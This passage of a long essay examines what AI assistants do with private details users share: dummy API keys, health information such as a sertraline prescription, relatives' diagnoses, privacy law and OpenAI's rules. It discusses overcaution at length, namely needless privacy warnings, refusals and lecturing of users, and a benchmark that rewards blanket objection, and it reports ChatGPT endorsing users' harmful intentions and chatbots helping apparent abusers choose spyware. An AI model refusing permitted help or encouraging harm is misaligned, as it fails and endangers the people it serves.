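Many strings that look like secrets are harmless, as the developers in Rahman and colleagues' survey found. Replacing one dummy key with another does almost no damage, so the harm from a false alarm in the break-even calculation for blocking would be close to zero. Automatic replacement can therefore be worthwhile even though real keys are rare.

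Unnecessary warnings waste users' time, so an assistant should say nothing about a placeholder such as "your-key-here". In less obvious cases, the surrounding code often shows whether a key is real. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a language model that checks how a program uses a suspicious string, such as whether the program later sends it to another service to log in. In a test, this check removed 76% of the false alarms that customers had confirmed. When the code doesn't show whether the key is real, the assistant can say in one sentence that the user should replace it if it is.

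Occasionally the task depends on the actual password or key. If the booking system rejects the woman's key because she copied a space at the end, a tool that replaces the whole string will hide the fault she wants to find. A tool on her device could check for stray spaces, or use a placeholder that keeps the key's length and unusual characters. Docker lets users choose the placeholder partly because some agents check a key's format when they start. Someone who wants to know whether her password is strong doesn't need to show it to a model. Google's extension rated passwords with a program that ran entirely on the user's device.

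A user may also know that a key is live and decide to send it anyway. Perhaps she wants an agent to move an appointment tonight and has no proxy to hide the key from it. By Feinberg's standard, a tool may stop her long enough to make sure she knows the key is live, but should then let her go ahead. It could suggest a safer option, such as a key that works only for appointments and expires tomorrow, if the clinic offers one.

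Whether a user can decide for herself to risk sharing a key depends on what the key opens. A patient's key may open only her own appointments, while a receptionist's key to the same system may open every patient's record. The two keys could look exactly alike, so the assistant should ask whether a key gives access to anyone else's information before letting it through.

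## Should an assistant discourage people from sharing health information?

When people ask about their health, the sensitive detail is often what makes the answer useful. An assistant can fix a script without seeing its key, but it can't say what to expect from a medicine without knowing which one it is. Discouraging people from sharing such details may protect their privacy but leave them with worse advice, or none. Exposure of a diagnosis is also harder to undo than exposure of a key, which the user can cancel and replace.

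### What patients keep from their doctors

People hold back even from doctors, who have a duty of confidentiality. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 Americans online in two groups, one of adults of all ages and one of people aged 50 or over. In the all-ages group, 81.1% had at some time avoided telling a clinician something relevant to their care, compared with 61.4% in the older group. They most often hid that they disagreed with the clinician's advice or didn't understand it. But 15.5% of the all-ages group and 10.4% of the older group had deliberately not mentioned a medicine they took, which could lead a doctor to prescribe another that is dangerous in combination with it.

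The researchers also asked about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reports that among people who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5% of the first group and 40.0% of the second had kept it from a clinician. The table shows how often people gave some of the main reasons for staying silent, with the all-ages group first.

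| Reason for not telling a clinician | Everyday matters, such as diet or medicines | Depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or assault |
|---|---|---|
| Not wanting a lecture or a judgement | 81.8%, 64.1% | 66.4%, 53.4% |
| Embarrassment | 60.9%, 49.9% | 72.7%, 70.9% |
| Not wanting to take a difficult next step | 32.7%, 35.2% | 62.4%, 51.1% |
| Not wanting it in the medical record | 34.5%, 30.6% | 57.1%, 52.7% |

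Neither sample was representative, and a single omission ten years ago counted the same as a lifelong habit. Still, the two groups gave similar reasons despite their difference in age.

Judgement and embarrassment depend on another person's reaction, so some people may tell a chatbot what they wouldn't tell a doctor. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand et al., 2026) cites research in which people saw chatbots as less biased and had fewer negative feelings when using them. But a chatbot also keeps a record, so it doesn't remove the worry about records. A privacy warning reminds people of the record just as they are deciding what to say.

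### What goes wrong when details are missing

People also leave things out because they don't know what matters. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health chats, gives the example of a patient who asks how to lower a lab value and only later mentions that a clinician had said it was genetic and couldn't be changed.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much less useful an assistant is when it relies on what people tell it. They gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some people used one of three models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

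When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, compared with only 66% to 73% in conversation with participants. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later.

Missing details explain only part of the problem. Participants using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, a lower rate than among people who used other methods. So more than half of the total loss in accuracy came after the model replied, when people failed to pick out its correct suggestions. The participants also had no privacy at stake, since the symptoms weren't theirs. People worried about exposure would presumably leave out more.

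Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that doesn't include what a particular patient takes. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) points out that only the patient may have this information, so the model can't get it from training or look it up. A checklist in *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (2025) covers details whose absence may make an answer less safe. These include current medicines, doses and family history, all of which the woman with the broken script supplied, as well as access to care, such as insurance cover.

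An assistant can ask for the health information it needs. *Towards Better Health Conversations*, a paper by Google researchers (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), describes a chatbot that asks clarifying questions about a health concern. In random order, 130 people discussed their own health questions with this chatbot and with an ordinary version of Gemini. They rated the chatbot that asked questions as more helpful and more relevant to their situation. In earlier interviews, people valued such questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. These are opinions about the conversation, and nobody checked whether the advice was more accurate. The researchers also excluded mental health from the comparison with Gemini.

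An assistant can get people to share more by asking questions, as the malicious chatbots did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but questions can also reduce what people share. Someone who doesn't know which result matters may upload her whole medical file. If the assistant asks "Do you take any other medicines?", she can answer in a few words.

### Sharing more doesn't guarantee safer advice

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In 5,657 of them, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat. A Gemini model rated ChatGPT's replies in these conversations twice, first without that history and then with it. Seeing the history led the model to change about a quarter of its low-risk ratings to high-risk.

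Giving the judging model the user's history changed its risk ratings most for fitness advice. Fasting or heavy lifting may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. The model rated 28% to 38% of fitness conversations as high-risk without the user's history, depending on the country, and 55% to 68% with it.

These results show why medical history matters, but not that sharing it with ChatGPT is enough to make its advice safe. In the risky cases examined, the user had usually already mentioned the important fact, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT used such facts to adapt its tone and content but didn't add a warning or suggest seeing a doctor. Those users gave up some privacy without getting safer advice.

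An AI model made the ratings, and the study didn't track anyone's health. The users in this part of the study also had riskier conversations than average to begin with. Even so, a company that encourages people to share their history should be able to show that its assistant uses that history to keep them safe.

### Which privacy laws cover a health chat

The main health-privacy law in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them, but not to consumer chatbots. If a patient copies her prescription into a chatbot, HIPAA still protects the clinic's record but not her copy. According to EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), a hospital can't sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, but no such federal rule applies to OpenAI.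 OpenAI says it doesn't sell users' personal data.

Sara Geoghegan is senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), she says that ChatGPT "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises". That is too strong for some states, since OpenAI accepts in its *Health Privacy Notice* that some of what users provide may count as consumer health data under laws in Washington and Nevada.

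Washington's My Health My Data Act lets a company collect health data only with the person's consent or as far as necessary to provide something they have asked for. Answering a question about sertraline easily meets the second condition. Training a future model on the question less clearly meets it, so a company would probably need the person's consent for that. Under the Act, accepting general terms of use isn't consent, and leaving on a training setting that is on by default may not be either.

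Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans companies from processing data about someone's health unless an exception applies. For a consumer chatbot, the most obvious exception is explicit consent to a specified purpose. Someone who types her symptoms has chosen to send them, but she may not have explicitly agreed to anything. The rule also applies to American companies that offer their services to people in Europe.

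Both laws cover ordinary chats that HIPAA does not. But they rely on consent, so a company can meet their requirements with a well-designed button and still leave the user unsure what she has agreed to.

### New York's advice to leave it out

On 9 November 2026, New York's Division of Consumer Protection advised people to keep medical diagnoses and laboratory results out of AI chatbots, along with names, passwords and social security numbers. The state's acting chief information officer, Jenson Jacob, told people never to share "health information", according to the news site FingerLakes1.com's *New York warns against sharing private information with AI chatbots* (2026). In August, the Ohio Attorney General's *Are there privacy risks with AI use?* (2026) had given a milder warning that people who type information into a public chatbot lose some control over it.

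New York issued its alert because people increasingly use chatbots for things like health advice and emotional support, but someone who followed the alert strictly could hardly use them for either. The woman in the example would have to delete the drug, the dose and her brother's diagnosis. Her question would become "What should I expect from a new medicine?", which no assistant could answer usefully.

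The dangers New York mentions are identity theft and financial loss. Those are good reasons to leave out a Social Security number, which a health question never needs. A thief can do much less with the fact that somebody takes 50 mg of sertraline. Exposing a prescription carries other risks, such as embarrassment or trouble with an employer, and people vary in how much they mind them.

The advice is at least simple. Many people don't know which health details are relevant, so they would struggle to follow a rule to share only those, and may be safer leaving out the whole file. But the state could have told people to remove names, dates of birth and record numbers from a lab report before asking about the results. That would prevent most identity theft and still let them get an answer.

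### ChatGPT's invitation to connect medical records

OpenAI takes the opposite approach. In January 2026, it announced a separate area of ChatGPT for health in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). A redesigned version opened to American users in July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can now connect hospital records and data from phone apps such as Apple Health. ChatGPT may then use them to explain a new test result or find a restaurant suitable for someone with an allergy.

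Connecting medical records helps people who don't know what to share, because the records may contain a relevant detail they would have forgotten to mention. But it also gives OpenAI a copy of far more information than answering one question usually needs.

The terms for the records differ from the terms for chats about them. The table is based on OpenAI's privacy notice, updated on 19 November 2026, and its current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*.

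| | Records the user connects | Chats that refer to those records |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI says it doesn't train its main models on them | OpenAI may train on them, depending on the user's settings |
| Advertising | OpenAI says it doesn't use them to target ads | No equivalent promise in the health notice |
| Memory | They don't create memories directly | They can create memories if memory is on |
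| Deletion | Within 30 days after the user disconnects the source | They stay in the history until the user deletes them |

The distinction between medical records and conversations about them protects users less than it seems to. If a user asks what her cholesterol result means, the reply will probably repeat the result, so the chat will then contain the most interesting part of the record. When she disconnects the hospital, OpenAI deletes its copy of the record but keeps the conversation.

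The terms also changed within a few months. On a version of the help page from September 2026 or later, OpenAI promised not to train on these chats or use them for advertising, whatever the user's training setting. Now it can train on them if the setting allows it. Geoghegan had warned in January that the company could change its terms at any time. A user who connected her records under the earlier promise might not learn of the change, since OpenAI says in its notice only that it "may" email or notify people about important changes.

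OpenAI has also weakened the separation between health chats and other chats. Conversations from the earlier version remain in their own project, and ChatGPT can't use memories from that project elsewhere. In the current version, memories from a health conversation can shape other chats unless the user sets up such a project herself. Sharing with other services has more protection. For example, before ChatGPT sends a training plan based on a user's health data to her running partner, it checks that this matches her request and may ask her to confirm.

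### Privacy warnings when someone is in distress

A privacy warning may do the most harm to people who most need an answer. In Levy and colleagues' surveys, people cited wanting to keep something out of their medical record as a reason for about a third of everyday omissions, but more than half of omissions about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or assault. A notice that the company stores chats and may let reviewers read them would confirm the fear that already kept many of these people silent.

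The closest evidence on warnings is the comic-strip study by Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, in which some characters decided not to post once they saw how identifiable they were. Real people writing to a chatbot may react less strongly than characters posting to strangers on Reddit, but some would probably close the chat.

Under Feinberg's standard, the graver and less reversible a harm is, the stronger the reason to step in. This counts against a warning about sharing health information when someone writes that she is thinking about killing herself, because the gravest and least reversible harm is her death. The assistant should respond to that risk and help her reach a person who can help before it tells her how her messages are stored.

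Addiction raises a similar problem, because the most incriminating detail may be the one that matters for safety. Heavy drinkers who stop suddenly can have seizures, so an assistant helping someone quit needs to know how much she drinks. Levy and colleagues mention an old belief that clinicians should double the amount of alcohol a patient admits to. If a warning makes her give a lower figure, the assistant may tell her that stopping at once is safe when it isn't. Her answer could still hurt her later, for example in a custody dispute, so if she asks whether the chat is confidential, the assistant shouldn't promise that it is.

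Abuse is an exception to the rule that the assistant can leave privacy until later. A violent partner who shares the user's phone may read the conversation that evening, so the provider's policy on training hardly matters. The assistant should mention this risk early, together with how to get help, and explain how to delete the chat or use a temporary one. The warning may also make the user more willing to talk, since people in Kwesi and colleagues' survey said they would confide more if they could delete their chats.

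These arguments assume that talking to the assistant helps. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's judging model rated 23% to 34% of conversations about emotional wellbeing as high-risk, even without the user's history. In some, ChatGPT agreed with a user's harmful intentions or encouraged the user to rely on it instead of a professional. An assistant that avoids scaring people away with privacy warnings still has to direct them to people who can help.

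### Protection after the answer

A provider can protect people in distress without asking them to read anything, by storing health conversations separately, leaving them out of training and keeping them out of memory unless the user asks. These measures don't make the assistant's answers worse, and they do little harm when applied by mistake, for example to a writer's chat about a novel's depressed hero.

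These measures would serve a frightened user better than a warning, but they can't prevent every kind of exposure. The provider still holds the conversation for a time, so a hacker could steal it or a court could demand it. The user also has to trust the provider to keep its promises, and OpenAI's change of terms shows that such promises may not last. A law that bars companies from training on health chats, or limits how long they keep them, would be firmer than a company's own policy.

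Memory is the hardest of these measures to get right, because forgetting can be dangerous. Suppose the woman asks in March about ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking it with sertraline raises the risk of bleeding. An assistant could warn her if it remembered her prescription, but otherwise it might suggest a dose without a warning. However, an assistant that remembers the prescription could also mention her antidepressant while a colleague is looking at her screen.

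Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest health profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under her control. After answering her, the assistant could also ask, "Would you like me to remember that you take sertraline, so I can check other medicines against it?" Weighing a specific benefit against a specific risk is easier for her than deciding about memory in general. If the user is in crisis, the assistant should wait until a calmer conversation to ask.

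### The question about sertraline

The woman chose to mention her drug and dose, and the answer to her question depends on both. Removing or blocking these details would not be justified under the five conditions for overriding a user. A warning would be permissible, since it leaves the choice to her, but it would do little to improve her question. If she doesn't want the conversation in her history, she could use a temporary chat, and a link to that option beside the message box would be enough.

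The assistant should use what she has shared. It can tell her that 50 mg is a common starting dose, describe the usual side effects and say how long the drug takes to work. It should also ask whether her doctor knows that her brother has bipolar disorder. She may have forgotten to mention it or not wanted it in her record. If the doctor doesn't know, the most useful advice is to tell them soon, and to call quickly if she starts needing very little sleep or feeling unusually elated.

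The assistant can reply without her date of birth, the clinic's name or a photograph of the prescription label, which might show her address. If she had attached the photograph, a tool on her device could offer to crop it to the drug's name and dose.

If she had asked only about the script and mentioned her prescription in passing, the assistant wouldn't need the drug or the dose. A tool on her device could flag this before she sent the message and offer to cut the sentence. The decision would be hers, and she might keep the sentence to explain why she was tired and impatient.

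## What should an assistant do with other people's private information?

The woman with the broken script can decide whether an AI company learns about her antidepressant, but she can't consent on behalf of her brother Daniel to sharing his bipolar disorder. Software that protected Daniel wouldn't be paternalistic towards her. But it would be justified only if it prevented some harm, and one sentence about him in a stored chat will probably never hurt him.

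If it did, he could do little about it. He has no account with the company, so he can't delete the chat or opt out of training. In December 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Anyone a user had described in those logs probably never heard about the exposure.

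### How one person's privacy depends on another

Interdependent privacy, a term from Biczók and Chia's *Interdependent Privacy* (2013), means that what happens to one person's information depends partly on what other people choose to share. In the best-known case, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook to collect data about people who had agreed to take a survey and about their friends, who had not agreed to anything. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) also gives everyday examples, such as uploading a contact list.

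*Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) identifies three things that can make one person's privacy depend on another: social ties, similarities and differences. Daniel's diagnosis illustrates the first two. His sister can reveal it because they are close enough that he told her. Bipolar disorder also runs in families, so her message suggests a raised risk for any other siblings, even if she never mentions them. Differences matter when people are compared with each other. If most applicants for a flat volunteer proof of good credit, the landlord will suspect that anyone who doesn't has bad credit.

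These dependencies make it unworkable to require other people's consent before sharing anything about them. According to the law site Jotwell's review of the article, genetic testing companies ask only the customer for permission, although her profile also reveals something about her relatives. Someone who needed permission from everyone her words might expose could hardly describe her own family history, childhood or marriage.

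### Asking an adviser and building a file

Contextual integrity, the standard that information should move in ways that fit the setting it came from, is a better test than consent. Suppose a woman confides in a friend that she is drinking heavily. It would be fitting for him to tell a counsellor and ask how to help her, but not to start a file on her with photographs, the names of the bars she goes to, and the dates her colleagues remember her missing work.

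| | Asking a counsellor | Building a file |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One person with a duty of confidentiality | Anyone who later sees the file |
| Information | What the counsellor needs in order to advise him | Whatever he can find, from several parts of her life |
| Terms | In confidence, to help her | None |

The secret is the same in both cases, but most people who confide in a friend would accept that he might need advice, while hardly anyone expects him to investigate them. The file also combines facts that different people knew separately. Each colleague may have noticed one absence without knowing about the other absences or the drinking.

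An AI assistant falls between the two because the friend would ask it for the help he'd want from a counsellor, but its provider doesn't have a counsellor's duty of confidentiality. He can partly make up for this by leaving out her name, which the assistant doesn't need.

### How carefully people treat others' details

Earlier studies cited in *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that people resist having their own identifying details shared but care less about other people's. The students who tested Nezhad and colleagues' panel worked on documents about other people, and they sent most of the sensitive details when nothing stopped them.

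Some users do limit what they share about other people. One person interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, avoided saying anything about someone that they would be upset to have said to that person's face. That rule prevents unkindness better than it protects privacy. It would let Daniel's sister share his diagnosis, because he already knows about it and she could mention it to his face without upsetting anyone.

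Guo and colleagues asked 169 Americans to judge messages containing private information. Some judged as the sender, some as the recipient, and some as the person the message was about. For each situation, they saw nine versions of a message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information, and said which they would accept. They were less likely to accept versions with more detail or more identifying information. They were also less willing to accept identifying details when an AI agent would send the message.

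One participant imagined a friend telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent trauma, and accepted the general versions of the message but rejected the detailed ones. So people may not mind others talking about them if the details are left out. The study concerned messages to other people, not questions to an assistant, but users can also leave out such details when they talk to an assistant.

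Removing a name isn't always enough to protect someone. Another of the study's situations involves a message about a survivor of partner violence. The most detailed version without her name still includes the fact that she jogs in the park every morning and the support organisation she visits. A violent former partner who saw it might recognise her and know where to find her.

### The household exemption

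The European Union's GDPR doesn't apply to people who handle personal data purely for personal or household purposes, so Daniel's sister doesn't break it by asking an assistant about his diagnosis at home. The exemption wouldn't cover a nurse who pasted a patient's notes into a chatbot at work.

The exemption for purely personal activity in EU data protection law also has a limit. In late 1998, Bodil Lindqvist put up web pages for people preparing for confirmation in a Swedish parish. She described 18 colleagues in mildly humorous terms and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working part-time. A Swedish court fined her about €450, partly for handling sensitive data about the foot injury. She appealed, and the appeal court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) held that the remark was data about health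 and that her pages were not a purely personal activity.

The exemption did not cover Lindqvist because she had made the information available to an indefinite number of people, as Mondaq's *The First ECJ Interpretation of the Data Privacy Directive* explains. The case arose under an older law, but Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist* concludes that the reasoning also applies to the current exemption. The exemption covers a user who asks an assistant about her brother, but it may no longer cover her if she publishes the conversation on the open web.

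The exemption protects the user but not the company. Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for people's personal activities, so the company must have a legal basis for storing what users write about others, keep it secure and answer requests to see or delete it. Health information is especially difficult because Daniel's sister can't give the company explicit consent on his behalf. He has a right to ask the company to delete what it holds about him, but he would first have to know that the chat existed, and the company would have to identify him among the millions of people its users mention.

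### What refusing would cost

Most advice about life involves somebody else, so an assistant that avoided the problem by declining to discuss people who haven't agreed to it would have to refuse many requests for help. A son looking after a mother with dementia has to describe her symptoms and medicines. A parent who has found a blade in a teenager's room needs to say so. In both cases, the person whose privacy is at stake would probably suffer most from a refusal.

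Asking for consent can also be impossible or dangerous. A woman whose husband hits her can't safely ask his permission to describe it. He also has little claim to her silence, since what he did is part of her life too. Even a polite reminder to respect his privacy would suggest that she was wrong to ask for help.

Researchers don't seem to have measured how often assistants refuse or lecture people who ask everyday questions about a partner or a parent. In the closest study, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) put real questions from survivors of abuse to four chatbots. Two were general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and two were built for survivors. All four tried to answer every question.

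Experts found 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. The most common safety problem was failing to warn that a step might alert the abuser or make him more violent. So the immediate danger for these users was bad advice. However, the researchers had told the general models that the user was a victim who wanted a safe solution, which may have made refusals less likely. A frightened person might leave out that context and just ask how to find out what her husband has put on her phone.

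There is better evidence about how refusals sound. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models gave an ethical or legal objection in 70% of refusals and rarely expressed empathy. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Even when refusing requests about suicide or self-harm, models told users about 40% of the time that what they had asked for was wrong.

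Some of those requests were for help such as instructions for a knife attack, so a firm tone was often reasonable. It would be cruel, though, if an assistant mistook a worried sister for a snoop. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users and mental health professionals wanted models to ask a clarifying question before refusing. One user had been chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model mistook this for a request for medical advice.

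Tests of privacy awareness can encourage needless refusals. Hussain and colleagues gave eight older open models 97 invented situations in which someone was about to share information about several people. Sharing was inappropriate in every situation, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100% on appropriateness. Alibaba's two largest Qwen models judged sharing inappropriate at least 91% of the time, but correctly identified the other people affected only 61% to 73% of the time. A fair test would also include situations where sharing is appropriate, such as a son asking about his mother's medicines.

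### Advice about someone else

When someone wants advice about another person, the assistant should normally just help. If the chat were exposed, it would seldom do the other person much harm, while the user may badly need the answer, often for that person's sake. The son can describe his mother's confusion, falls and heart medicine, and the assistant should use all of it. It can call her "your mother" in the reply even if he gave her name.

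A privacy notice would do little here because he already knows he is writing about his mother. If a tool on his device can replace her name with one click, it may offer to do so, as long as the offer doesn't delay his question. The assistant should ask for more information only if the answer would change its advice, so it should ask what other medicines she takes but not which town she lives in.

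### Documents that contain names

Suppose a teacher pastes in reports on 28 pupils and asks the assistant to make the style consistent. Some of the reports mention a learning difficulty or trouble at home. The assistant doesn't need the pupils' names to edit the style, so a tool on her device should suggest replacing them with placeholders before she sends the reports, then restore the names in the result.

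Each pupil needs a separate placeholder so that the assistant doesn't confuse one with another. The assistant can't sort a class list alphabetically if numbers replace the names, so the tool could sort the list itself. A report about the only pupil who uses a wheelchair identifies him even without his name, and the tool could point out the mention of the wheelchair.

Liu and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose between a mode that favours useful answers and one that favours privacy. That choice is sensible for people's own details, but with the pupils' details, the teacher would get a better answer while the children bore the risk. The tool could therefore use placeholders for other people's names by default and let her restore one when the task needs it. The school should decide whether she may send the reports at all, since she is at work and the household exemption doesn't apply.

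If the reports have already reached the assistant, it should do the work and mention once that she could use placeholders next time.

### Finding or profiling someone

Suppose a man gives an assistant a woman's name, an old photograph and her last known employer, and asks where she lives now. He may be an old friend, or she may have moved to get away from him. The assistant should ask why he wants to find her, although it can't check his answer and a stalker would probably lie.

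The question is still useful because most honest purposes can be met more safely without a home address. If he wants to renew a friendship, the assistant can help him write a letter for a mutual friend to pass on, which leaves the woman free to ignore it. If he needs to serve court papers, he can use a professional process server. Someone looking for a relative lost in a war can ask the Red Cross, which traces missing people. The assistant should decline to work out a private person's address or daily movements, or to help anyone track that person secretly, whatever reason the user gives.

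The assistant is justified in being stricter here than with advice, because an honest man it wrongly turns away loses some time, while a violent man it wrongly helps may kill the woman he asked about.

Software makes this kind of search easier by combining scraps of information, and not all models refuse to do it. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested image-reading models on tasks involving private information and found that refusal rates varied widely by model, kind of information and language. Prakash and colleagues also asked chatbots questions that seemed to come from abusers, such as which spyware works on a recent iPhone. All four chatbots could help such people, and the two designed for survivors answered two-thirds of these questions.

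A survivor of abuse may also ask about tracking technology, so refusing to discuss it would hurt her. It helps to consider whose device or movements the request concerns. If she needs to find a tracker on her own car, the assistant should explain how and warn her that removing it could alert the person who put it there. A request to hide a tracker on someone else's car is different, even if the user says he is worried about his wife.

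Keeping a file on someone is also sometimes legitimate. A woman who keeps a dated record of her husband's threats is collecting evidence of what he did to her, for the police or a court. The assistant should help her and suggest keeping the record where he can't find it. Checking that a landlord owns the flat he is advertising is also fine, because it answers only one question.

### Passing the information on

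What a user tells an assistant about someone can do more harm once it reaches people who know that person. If Lindqvist wrote her parish pages today, she might ask an assistant to make them funnier. The assistant should help her with the passages about her colleagues' hobbies, but suggest leaving out one colleague's injured foot unless that colleague has agreed to include it. Parishioners don't need the medical reason for the colleague's shorter hours to know whom to telephone.

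In a case like this, the assistant should ask whether the person knows the detail is being shared, and offer a draft that works without it. An email organising meals for a colleague after surgery can say that she is recovering at home without saying what the surgeon removed. If the assistant is an agent sending the email itself, it should get an answer first, because the user can't take the detail back once colleagues have read it.

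The assistant should decline to help someone humiliate a person by spreading private material, such as a former partner's intimate messages. It shouldn't demand the consent of the people discussed when the purpose is to protect someone. For example, a neighbour reporting a neglected child to social services has good reason not to ask the parents first. Journalism can also justify going without consent, since reporters often publish what people would rather hide. Hussain and colleagues mention a journalist who pasted other people's WhatsApp messages into a chatbot to draft an article. The assistant could help with the article and still suggest removing the names of people who don't matter to the story.

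Users can also share a whole chat by accident. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, analysed 100,342 conversations that people had shared through public links from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. About 8% contained private or sensitive details. The researchers didn't count other people's details separately, and in a check, their software missed about three in ten of the conversations that people judged risky.

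In the longer conversations, 60% of the private details came in the last quarter. A user who rereads only the beginning before sharing a link could easily miss them. The sharing window could scan the whole conversation and list the people it names. The user already has her answer by then, so she loses nothing by removing a name.

### Daniel's diagnosis

Daniel's sister is asking for advice, so the assistant should use his diagnosis without comment. A tool on her device could change "my brother Daniel" to "my brother" before she sends the message. But replacing "bipolar disorder" with "a health condition" would spoil the answer, because the risk she needs to know about is specific to that illness.

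The assistant should respond differently to other requests involving the same diagnosis. If she wanted help telling their cousins about it, the assistant should ask whether Daniel would mind. If she wanted it to read his social media posts every day for signs of mania, it should suggest talking to him about which signs to watch for and whom to call. She may have good reason to worry, but he should have a say in how she watches over him, at least while he is well enough.

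Memory needs the most care, because it can turn many innocent requests for advice into a file that nobody meant to create. A woman who discusses her marriage every evening for a year may leave the company that runs the assistant with a detailed record of her husband. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember, change or forget something.

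About 7% of the memories contained information in categories the GDPR specially protects, most often health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save such information unless the user asks. GPT-4o classified the memories and agreed with human annotators about three-quarters of the time, so the 7% figure is approximate. It also doesn't measure how many of the memories were about someone other than the user.

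By default, the assistant should remember nothing about Daniel. If his sister agrees to let it remember her prescription, it could also offer to save "family history of bipolar disorder". That is part of her own medical background and would matter if she later asked about a different antidepressant. The phrase doesn't reveal which relative is ill. An entry saying that her brother Daniel has bipolar disorder would add nothing to the medical advice and could resurface when she asks for help with a speech for his wedding.

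## What are today's assistants told to do, and what do they do?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on what the company wants Claude to be like. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude, and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a set of ranked rules, many with examples of good and bad replies. Neither company promises that its models always behave as described. Anthropic says it will report the differences in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models.

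OpenAI's rules mostly cover what a model does with private details once it has them. They give little guidance on whether it should tell a user that she didn't need to send those details.

OpenAI has updated its rules at least twice since the October 2025 version. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update added principles for teenagers, and the August 2026 update covered teenagers again, along with questions based on false premises. The company's summaries mention no change to the privacy rules, though both updates included smaller edits.

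### How OpenAI ranks its rules

Neither users nor developers (companies that build products on OpenAI's models) can override a root rule. Either can override a user-level rule by explicitly asking for something else. Context alone can override a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate gets swearing without requesting it. OpenAI puts as many rules as possible in the guideline category, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

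These rules matter most for disclosures:

| Rule | Level | What it asks of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people's privacy | Root | Decline requests for private information about people |
| Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content | Root | Translate, summarise or reformat private text that the user supplies |
| Do not reveal privileged information | Root | Keep what the user shares from other parties unless she authorises it |
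| Do not lie | User | Don't deliberately withhold facts that would change her understanding |
| Avoid overstepping | User | Change only what she asked to change |
| Highlight possible misalignments | Guideline | Mention a problem briefly, then respect her decision |
| Avoid being condescending or patronizing | Guideline | Don't judge or over-explain |

### The user's own details

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gives his income and social security number and asks whether he qualifies for a tax credit. The model finds a website that offers an instant check if the model puts both numbers in the web address. OpenAI says the model should ignore that site, keep looking for a legitimate source, and answer from the income alone.

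OpenAI treats any web request containing sensitive user data as a side effect that the model should minimise. Before a model sends private information to an outside party, it should consider how sensitive the information is, whether the recipient is trustworthy, and whether sending it fits what the user asked for. If the model asks the user to confirm, it should say what it will send and to whom. This is close to contextual integrity, because whether it is fine to send the same information can depend on who receives it.

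But the user in the example never needed to give his social security number, and the reply doesn't tell him so. He may keep typing it into chats, even though OpenAI's rules protect it from a suspicious website.

The model is usually right to say nothing about a user's health details. Another guideline is not to make personal comments that the user didn't ask for. If the woman with the broken script had mentioned her antidepressant only in passing, the right response would be to fix the script without mentioning the antidepressant.

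### The key in her script

OpenAI has no rule about a user who pastes her own password or key. It forbids models to gather credentials for their own purposes, but that is a different problem. We have to use rules written for other cases to work out what ChatGPT should do with the clinic key.

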